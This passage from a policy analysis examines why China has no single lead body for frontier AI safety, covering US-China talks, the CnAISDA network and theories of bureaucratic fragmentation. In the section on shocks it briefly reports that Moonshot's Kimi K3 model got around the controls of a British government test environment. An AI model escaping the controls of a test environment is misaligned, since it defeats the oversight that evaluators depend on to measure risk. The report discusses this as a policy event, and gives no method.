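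None of these people or bodies tests models. Xi could impose obligations on any Chinese company, and the Ministry of Commerce can control what companies export, but both would need someone else to explain how a Chinese laboratory had measured a risk.

The two governments planned the November round at the Washington summit. They also agreed there to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, according to the White House account in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Bessent had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

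A week before the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 18–19 November, Bessent described plans to hold the next round around the time of the summit. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Because he spoke beforehand, his remarks do not establish that the exchange took place, or who spoke for China if it did.

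An exchange of testing methods would expose the weakness of China's divided leadership more than earlier talks did. Someone would have to decide whether to send people from CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua or the security services, and which methods they could share. CnAISDA could introduce the experts to each other, but it cannot order its members to disclose their tests. A vice premier could solve the problem for one meeting by telling each body to send someone, but a permanent exchange would be harder to run this way.

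Divided leadership could also slow China's response to a warning sent through the incident channel. If American officials warned Beijing that hackers were using a downloaded Chinese model to attack hospitals, the office that received the warning would need to find someone to check it and then bring in the agencies that could act. During a fast attack, even a few hours of confusion about who should do this could cause serious harm.

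### Would a single lead have produced better talks?

The US experience suggests that a testing institute alone does not solve the problem. The US has CAISI, which tests models, but the Treasury Secretary led the US side in the September talks. He Lifeng may have handled AI for China because he already led its trade talks with Washington. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that both countries send senior officials and technical experts together. China could do this now, though a lead institute would make the experts easier to choose.

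Much of the delay also had other causes. According to the former official in ChinaTalk, the Trump administration at first dismissed AI safety entirely. Shortly before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. While the US government was uninterested, a Chinese institute would have had nobody to negotiate with.

Export controls are another obstacle. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety and that only maximum pressure through export controls can change its calculations. If McGuire is right, a better-organised Chinese delegation would still put access to chips ahead of safety. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel blames the failure of earlier talks on mutual grievances, unrelated disputes and low trust. Both sides had these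 problems, and a new institute in Beijing would not have removed them.

Chinese experts want technical cooperation, within limits. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has proposed exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Concordia AI reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports sharing methods for testing models but says China would not accept risk assessments "defined unilaterally by the US". A recognised Chinese testing body could make Cai's condition easier to meet, because China would bring its own methods to the discussion.

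### What would a lead body change at home?

Divided leadership is probably the main reason China lacks an obvious partner for companies testing their models, a common threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, and a clear contact for foreign officials with technical questions. If Beijing had founded an institute on the British model in 2025, with skilled staff and a clear mandate but no regulatory powers, it could have provided all three. Z.ai would have known where to go for help testing GLM-5.3, and different testers could have checked their results against the same published threshold.

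Such an institute could not have forced Alibaba or DeepSeek to publish results, or stopped Z.ai from releasing weights. Beijing would need binding rules for that, and it could introduce them without a new institute, for example through the CAC's filing standard. Weak rules are therefore the main reason for the low rate of publication, though rivalry between agencies may make strong rules harder to write.

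Separately, the shortage of computing power encourages Chinese companies to publish their models' weights, which lets users run the models without guardrails. An institute could measure this danger, but it could not supply the chips that would let more companies keep their best models on their own servers.

Competition also shortens the time that companies are willing to spend on testing. Z.ai waited two weeks while its rivals prepared their own models. An institute might have persuaded several companies to accept the same waiting period, so that none fell behind another Chinese company by being careful. It could have done much less about their fear of falling behind American companies.

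## Is divided leadership a deliberate choice or an unsettled question?

Chinese officials have not publicly explained why no single body leads on frontier AI safety, so outsiders have to infer the reason from what Beijing has and hasn't done. Four explanations each fit part of the record. The leaders may have chosen this arrangement, or they may be undecided. Rival agencies may have blocked one another. Or the leadership may be letting several bodies try different methods before it adopts one.

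### A deliberate choice

China gained a good deal from CnAISDA while giving up very little. By late 2024, a country needed its own institute to join the foreign institutes' discussions, and CnAISDA let China present one without founding a new agency. Singer and colleagues see three advantages in the design: the government avoided choosing among institutions with overlapping claims, stayed free to decide later how to regulate frontier models, and imposed no binding tests on developers only weeks after DeepSeek's R1 model had shown that Chinese companies could compete with the best American ones.

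Asia Society argues more broadly that China's whole system of AI governance is "fragmented by design", with agencies and political networks pursuing overlapping agendas and checking each other's authority. In its account, this pattern has grown stronger since the 2022 Party Congress because Xi has balanced senior leaders' portfolios and has not put all of AI under one chain of command. A leader in Xi's position could have good reason to divide authority this way, because if one subordinate controlled the money, the rules and the testing, the leader would depend on that person's account of what AI can do.

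If China's leaders chose divided leadership deliberately, they are probably content with it. Officials would then defend the network as a good model, give it little money, and respond to an accident by assigning new tasks to existing bodies.

These advantages show only why leaders might like the arrangement, and they could have had some of them with a single institute. Britain's institute has no regulatory powers, so Beijing could have founded one like it without imposing a binding test on anyone. The argument about portfolios explains why Xi would not hand all of AI policy to one person, but a technical institute with a hundred staff and no power over companies would hardly change the balance of power among top leaders.

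Asia Society is also less sure elsewhere in the same briefing that the arrangement is deliberate. It finds that China still lacks an overall policy on frontier AI, and that when an issue touches many priorities, "ownership remains blurred", which sounds more like confusion than a plan. The briefing describes a similar division of expertise and authority in Washington without suggesting that anyone designed it.

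### An unsettled question

The leaders may not have decided how dangerous frontier AI is, or who should deal with the danger. Their advisers have given them conflicting assessments. CAICT ranked loss of control low, for example, but TC260 later warned about self-improving AI. A Politburo member who read both would struggle to judge the value of a national testing institute.

The government has also changed course on legislation. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that by July 2026 the NDRC was promising to speed up the AI law that the 2025 legislative plan had left out. The bulletin also lists a Politburo meeting that month which called for improving the "AI governance system" (人工智能治理体系), a phrase that does not specify who should make the improvements.

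That July, Xi asked the World AI Conference 当算法参与决策，安全如何保障？ ("when algorithms take part in decisions, how can safety be guaranteed?"), according to the text printed by People's Daily, and said the international community had to work out the answer together. This is weak evidence of indecision, since speakers often open with questions they intend to answer. Premier Li Qiang's remark a year earlier that the balance between development and security still needed consensus is a little stronger evidence, because he was talking about the policy itself.

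Such slowness would not be unusual. Asia Society points out that governments took years to build institutions for nuclear technology, even though the first atomic test in 1945 had shown everyone what was at stake. It doubts that AI will ever produce such a clear demonstration. It also finds that the United States has not decided which part of its government should evaluate frontier models.

If the leadership were undecided, it would probably leave rival bidders without an answer and issue stronger warnings without naming an agency to act on them. A serious accident could then lead to a quick decision if it changed the leaders' minds.

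Indecision is too easy an explanation, because almost anything a government has not done can count as evidence of it. The Third Plenum's deadline for an oversight system is not until 2029, so in 2026 a government with no plan would look much the same as one with an unhurried plan.

### Rivalry between agencies

Political scientists have a well-developed theory of how Chinese agencies obstruct each other, called "fragmented authoritarianism", which Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed in 1988. *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (Mertha, 2009) summarises the theory as saying that the agencies and regions that must carry out a policy bend it towards their own goals, so policy changes in small steps, through bargaining.

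*Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) traces the bargaining to the way authority is divided among Chinese agencies by rank and function. A large project usually needs the help of several agencies, and often "no single body has authority over the others". Each agency can in effect veto the project, so its supporters trade concessions until everyone agrees. The reforms of the 1980s reinforced this bargaining. Officials who lost an argument were less likely to be purged, and many agencies had to raise more of their own money, which gave them more reason to protect their jurisdiction.

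On this theory, supporters of a national AI safety institute needed the backing of at least the CAC, which regulates AI services, and MIIT, which has many of the testers. They probably also needed the Ministry of Science and Technology, which had represented China at Bletchley. Each could welcome an institute it controlled but had reason to resist one that another agency controlled. A network of existing institutions is a likely result because every member keeps its staff and budget.

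Sheehan has the most direct evidence that something like this happened. Foreign experts had told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for the November 2024 meeting in San Francisco. Chinese scientists and policy experts then pressed the government to create one. The bureaucracy debated the idea through the late summer and autumn, and Sheehan heard that different parts of it were competing to own the new body. It eventually settled on CnAISDA, an association of existing organisations. Sheehan and others also heard that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC. The NDRC may have been an acceptable compromise because it had no testers of its own to promote, though its growing influence over AI policy would explain the choice just as well.

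New bodies have kept appearing. Beijing's city government opened a centre for testing data and AI security in March 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026), although the city already had Zeng Yi's institute. The second MIIT benchmark that Chen reported followed in July. In November a national ethics committee for emerging technologies started work at Fudan University in Shanghai, according to CGTN's *China forms new ethics body to guide emerging tech* (2026).

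According to Mertha, an agency that does not pursue its official mandate may look weak or irrelevant, which is dangerous when the government is cutting staff. Any body that can claim AI safety as part of its mandate therefore has a motive to start its own project. But some of the new bodies may simply be useful, and the Fudan committee's remit is much wider than AI.

Lieberthal and Lampton themselves limit the theory's scope. It came from research on economic decisions, especially large investments, and the contributors to their book found much less bargaining in education, personnel policy and the armed forces. Bargaining seems to require tangible resources to compete for and policies loose enough to allow it. AI safety clearly meets the second condition but only partly meets the first. Its budgets are probably small, although access to companies' models and the right to write standards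 are worth having.

The research institutes may behave differently from the ministries. In the same book, Nina Halpern studied the policy institutes that served Premier Zhao Ziyang in the 1980s. They competed to persuade the leaders through analysis and personal connections rather than trading resources, a relationship Halpern called "competitive persuasion". This describes Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zeng's institute better than bargaining does.

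The theory explains the very top of the system less well. It places the fragmentation below the leadership, and nobody in the cases that Lieberthal and Lampton collected seriously questioned the top leaders' right to redistribute power. *Chinese Politics as Fragmented Authoritarianism* describes how Xi has since concentrated more power in leading groups of senior officials. Brødsgaard, who proposes the term "integrated fragmentation", notes that Western scholars widely see both a strong Party-state and forces pulling it apart. Rivalry between agencies can therefore explain a delay of several months much better than it can explain why Xi has let the division continue for almost two years since.

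### Planned experimentation

The Party has often let officials try several approaches to a problem before settling on one. In *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (2009), Heilmann calls this "foresighted tinkering" under "the shadow of hierarchy". Lower levels of government experiment, while senior leaders set broad priorities, protect the experiments they find useful, stop others, and decide which to extend nationwide.

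The reform of state-owned industry is Heilmann's main example. From the mid-1980s, officials ran many trials that combined changes to companies, government offices and welfare. Many of the trials failed, the companies' debts kept growing, and the leaders could not agree on what the state sector should eventually look like. But they learned from the trials what reform would cost and what to avoid. They acted decisively in 1992–93 under pressure from the Soviet collapse, in 1997–98 under pressure from the Asian financial crisis, and in 2001–02 under pressure from negotiations to join the World Trade Organization. Heilmann's earlier paper, *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008), describes the same sequence, in which experiments helped prepare reforms that outside events then triggered.

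China's AI testers use different scales and benchmarks, and this could be part of a similar process. The leadership could watch for a few years and then tell everyone to use the best method. The content tests for chatbots began as a technical document and became a national standard in a somewhat similar way.

Heilmann also offers a way to check whether divided leadership is a deliberate experiment. Outsiders cannot see policymakers learning as it happens, but they can see pilot projects, model sites and trial regulations. Several bodies doing similar work amount to an experiment only if somebody intends to compare the results. For frontier testing, no authority has publicly named competing pilots, said how it will compare them or set a date for a decision. The regulatory sandboxes that TC260 and the NDRC favour serve a different purpose, which is to let companies try out products.

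Scholars also disagree about whether *experimentation* in Heilmann's sense still works. It depends on officials who are willing to risk failure, and *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* (2023) describes the debate over its future under Xi. Some argue that the regime would endanger its own survival by discouraging local experiments. Heilmann warns against generalising. China learned quickly in foreign trade, for example, but much less well in fighting corruption.

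### The predictions and the record

The table compares each explanation's predictions with what has happened. Most of the predictions come from applying the theorists' ideas to a case they never discussed, since they wrote about dams, factories and investment projects.

| | Deliberate choice | Unsettled policy | Agency rivalry | Planned experimentation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A network appears as soon as China needs one abroad | Long silences and changes of course | Delay until the agencies agree | Several bodies start early, and a choice comes years later | Rival bodies from July 2024, CnAISDA in February 2025, no lead body since |
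| Budgets | Little for the network, steady funds for its members | Small, temporary sums | Each agency pays for its own testers | Funds for several named pilots | No visible budget for CnAISDA, while its members have their own |
| Official statements | Officials defend the network as the right model | Stronger warnings that name no agency | Several agencies claim a role | Officials announce pilots and compare them | Stronger warnings, several agencies claiming roles, no announced pilots |
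| Rival bids | Every serious bidder gets a place | Nobody gets an answer | A compromise protects the strongest institutions | All bidders get encouragement, then a comparison | A network of eight, without the new Beijing and Shanghai bodies |
| After a shock | New tasks for existing bodies | A quick decision, if leaders change their minds | A separate response from each agency | National use of the method that worked best | Separate responses in 2026, no lead body |

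The timing is the best evidence against a smooth, deliberate choice. According to Sheehan, China wanted an institute because it did not want to be left out of the San Francisco meeting. A network with no staff takes little time to set up, so a leadership that had already decided on one could have announced it before the meeting, but China announced it almost three months afterwards. DigiChina lists other possible reasons for the delay: bureaucratic friction, the lack of a precedent for such a body, foreign organisers who preferred "like-minded" partners, and fear of embarrassment if China founded an institute and was then not invited. The last two would be reasons to wait on purpose.

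The fate of the rival bids also fits a deliberate choice less well than it first seems. If the aim was to avoid picking winners, it is odd that CnAISDA's members do not include the two bodies that had bid most openly. A bargain among established institutions would better explain their absence, since the newcomers had less to bargain with. But Zeng got a place among CnAISDA's experts through his other post, so the organisers may have thought they had included him.

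CnAISDA's lack of money is much weaker evidence about whether the divided leadership is deliberate. It could mean that leaders want a weak network, that they are undecided, or that agencies want to keep their own testers.

Official statements are evidence mainly against planned experimentation, because governments normally announce their pilots. The statements also show how widely the claims have spread. At a briefing in November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC promised faster work on the AI law. At the same briefing, Wang said that the new World AI Cooperation Organization already had 38 founding members and that China was working to get it running, according to *China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit* (2026), a report by China's state radio. The foreign minister had signed the organization's founding agreement for China four months earlier.

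There is little evidence on shocks because nothing comparable to the Asian financial crisis has happened. The closest events came in 2026. American companies built models that were much better at cyberattacks, and in August Moonshot's Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, got around the controls of a British government test environment, as The Straits Times reported. In the next three months, the Minister of State Security called for the "swift establishment" of a risk control system, in China Daily's words, TC260 issued a new Framework, and the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls. Each acted within its own field, as one would expect if the agencies were rivals, but also if the leaders were happy with existing bodies. Neither the American models nor the Kimi K3 incident did visible damage inside China, so they show little about how the leadership would respond to an event that did.

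In a row-by-row comparison, agency rivalry fits the record somewhat better than the alternatives, mainly because of the delay and Sheehan's account of the debate. Its advantage is largest for the events of 2024 and much smaller for the period after that.

### Can leaders choose to postpone a choice?

The explanations are more compatible than the table suggests, because leaders can deliberately postpone a decision. They might think that frontier risks are real but some years away, that choosing between the CAC and MIIT would antagonize the agency passed over, and that a network is enough for now. Divided leadership would then be a deliberate choice, even though the question of who should lead was still open.

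AI Frontiers comes close to this view when it attributes CnAISDA's design to "political pragmatism". In its account, the government preferred not to pick one agency from among competing institutions. Rivalry would then be the reason for choosing this design, so the two explanations support each other.

The explanations may also apply to different stages. Competition between agencies could explain why the institute arrived late and as a network, and uncertainty about the risk could explain why no senior leader thought it worthwhile to overrule the agencies. CnAISDA's convenience, once it existed, could explain why nobody has replaced it. If several testers keep working in the meantime, the leadership may one day treat their results as an experiment, even though it never planned one. In Heilmann's account of state-owned industry, leaders who could not agree on a goal similarly learned from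 a decade of trials.

Two of the explanations do lead to different predictions. If Xi wants agencies to check each other, he has a lasting reason to keep responsibility for frontier AI safety divided, however good the tests become. If the leadership is experimenting, it should eventually pick a method and assign a body to run it.

Sheehan's informants described a bureaucracy that debated the question and then chose an association, so somebody made a decision. But ministries that could not agree on anything better would also have ended up with a network. The network was a deliberate choice by the leadership, in the sense that Singer and colleagues and Asia Society mean, only if someone with authority over the ministries considered a single lead body and rejected it. None of the published accounts identifies such a person or such a meeting.

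### Does the phrase cause the division?

The phrase about balancing development and safety could plausibly help keep authority divided, because it names no coordinator and gives every agency that serves either goal a claim. Mertha describes a similar effect in a dispute over a dam near Dujiangyan, an irrigation system more than 2,000 years old. While officials discussed the dam as part of developing western China, the cultural authorities had no standing. Once opponents described it as a threat to China's heritage, the Cultural Relics Bureau and the Ministry of Culture could join the argument. Officials describe AI policy as both development and safety from the start, so nearly every agency can take part without the issue first being redefined.

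Vague policies may add to the problem. Studies in Lieberthal and Lampton's book found that vague central policies led lower-level units to bargain over what they meant, and that middle-ranking officials tended to treat an ambivalent policy as no policy.

If the phrase were enough to cause division, though, there would be division wherever officials use it. There is not.

| Field or country | Does the phrase apply? | Who leads? |
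|---|---|---|
| Chinese internet policy before 2014 | Yes, in an early form | Nobody |
| Chinese internet policy since 2014 | Yes | The CAC |
| Chinese data policy before 2023 | Yes | The CAC |
| Chinese data policy since 2023 | Yes | The CAC and the National Data Administration share it |
| AI in Chinese banks and insurers | Yes | The financial regulator |
| Frontier AI safety in China | Yes | Nobody |
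| AI safety institutes in Canada, France and India | No | A network |
| Frontier AI testing in the United States | No | No settled lead |
| Frontier AI testing in Britain | No | The AI Security Institute |

The most useful comparison is within a single field over time. The leadership put one body in charge of the internet in 2014 and split authority over data in 2023. In both fields, the division of authority changed while the policy's wording stayed the same, so something other than the wording must have caused the change.

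The CAC's role in regulating content shows how firmly one agency can lead under the policy of balancing development and safety. By July 2026, the first stage of its campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules and removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the Merits & Tree bulletin. In banking and insurance, the National Financial Regulatory Administration issued guidance in June 2026 with 32 measures for developing and using AI securely, which Backer's blog post of 21 June 2026 reproduces. Banking is the weaker example because it had a strong regulator long before AI, whereas frontier AI safety is a new field and someone has to assign it a lead agency.

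Foreign governments that do not use the phrase "balancing development and safety" have ended up with networks or unclear leadership. Canada, France and India are imperfect comparisons because a network with a clear shared mandate may work well, and CnAISDA has no clear domestic mandate. The United States is a closer comparison because its expert testers also lack authority.

An official who did not want a powerful testing institute could still use the phrase as an excuse, objecting that the institute would put safety ahead of development. But Sheehan, Singer and colleagues, and Asia Society quote nobody who used this argument to defend the lack of a lead body. The phrase's clearest influence is on CnAISDA's name and remit, which pair development with safety, as DigiChina thought any Chinese institution's would. The phrase determined how the new body had to describe its purpose, but it probably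 had much less effect on whether there would be one body or eight.

### What outsiders cannot see

Much of the relevant evidence is not public, including the ministries' comments on each other's drafts, the papers that reached the Politburo in 2024, and any instruction to the NDRC about CnAISDA. Companies may also have run safety tests privately, as China Economic Review noted.

There could be a lead body that the government has not announced. The NDRC's coordinating role never became public. Asia Society mentions a reported leading group on semiconductors, with an office at the NDRC and a section for AI. Lieberthal and Lampton's book describes how the leading groups of the 1980s did important work without appearing on any organisation chart. A secret body would be of limited use, since developers would have to know where to send their models, but it could still settle disputes between ministries.

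Interviews help, but they reach only some of the people who matter. Even in the most open years of the 1980s, foreign scholars could regularly interview officials only up to the rank of vice minister, and they learned mostly from the economic agencies. They had almost no access to the civilian security services, which include the Ministry of State Security, or to the core of the propaganda system, to which the CAC partly belongs.

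Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. Their interviewees probably include people who helped found CnAISDA or know those who did, because these are the Chinese experts who most often meet foreigners. Such people are well informed about the lobbying, but they have some reason to describe the result as a sensible compromise, and they may not know why a senior leader approved it.

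The main English-language accounts are less independent of each other than they appear. The AI Frontiers article summarises a paper by the same three researchers. Sheehan, who also works at Carnegie, commented on a draft of that paper, and Asia Society cites it in describing CnAISDA. Their agreement that China preferred not to pick a winner therefore provides about as much evidence as one good study. Sheehan's report of competition inside the bureaucracy adds some evidence because it draws on what people told him directly, but he warns that turf wars are very hard to understand from outside.

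Official texts reliably show which agencies signed a rule, when they signed it and what it requires, because a ministry would find it hard to misstate these facts. They are a poor guide to motives because officials are expected to present every policy as the agreed view of a united leadership. The documents would therefore look very similar whether leaders were in a real dispute over AI safety or following a patient plan.

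Well-informed observers have also drawn wrong conclusions from such texts. Many took the Third Plenum's 2024 clause on AI oversight as a sign that China would soon have an institute to test models at home, but the body that was created deals with foreign counterparts instead. In September 2025 Geopolitechs expected the planned world AI organisation to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance, but this had not happened by July 2026.
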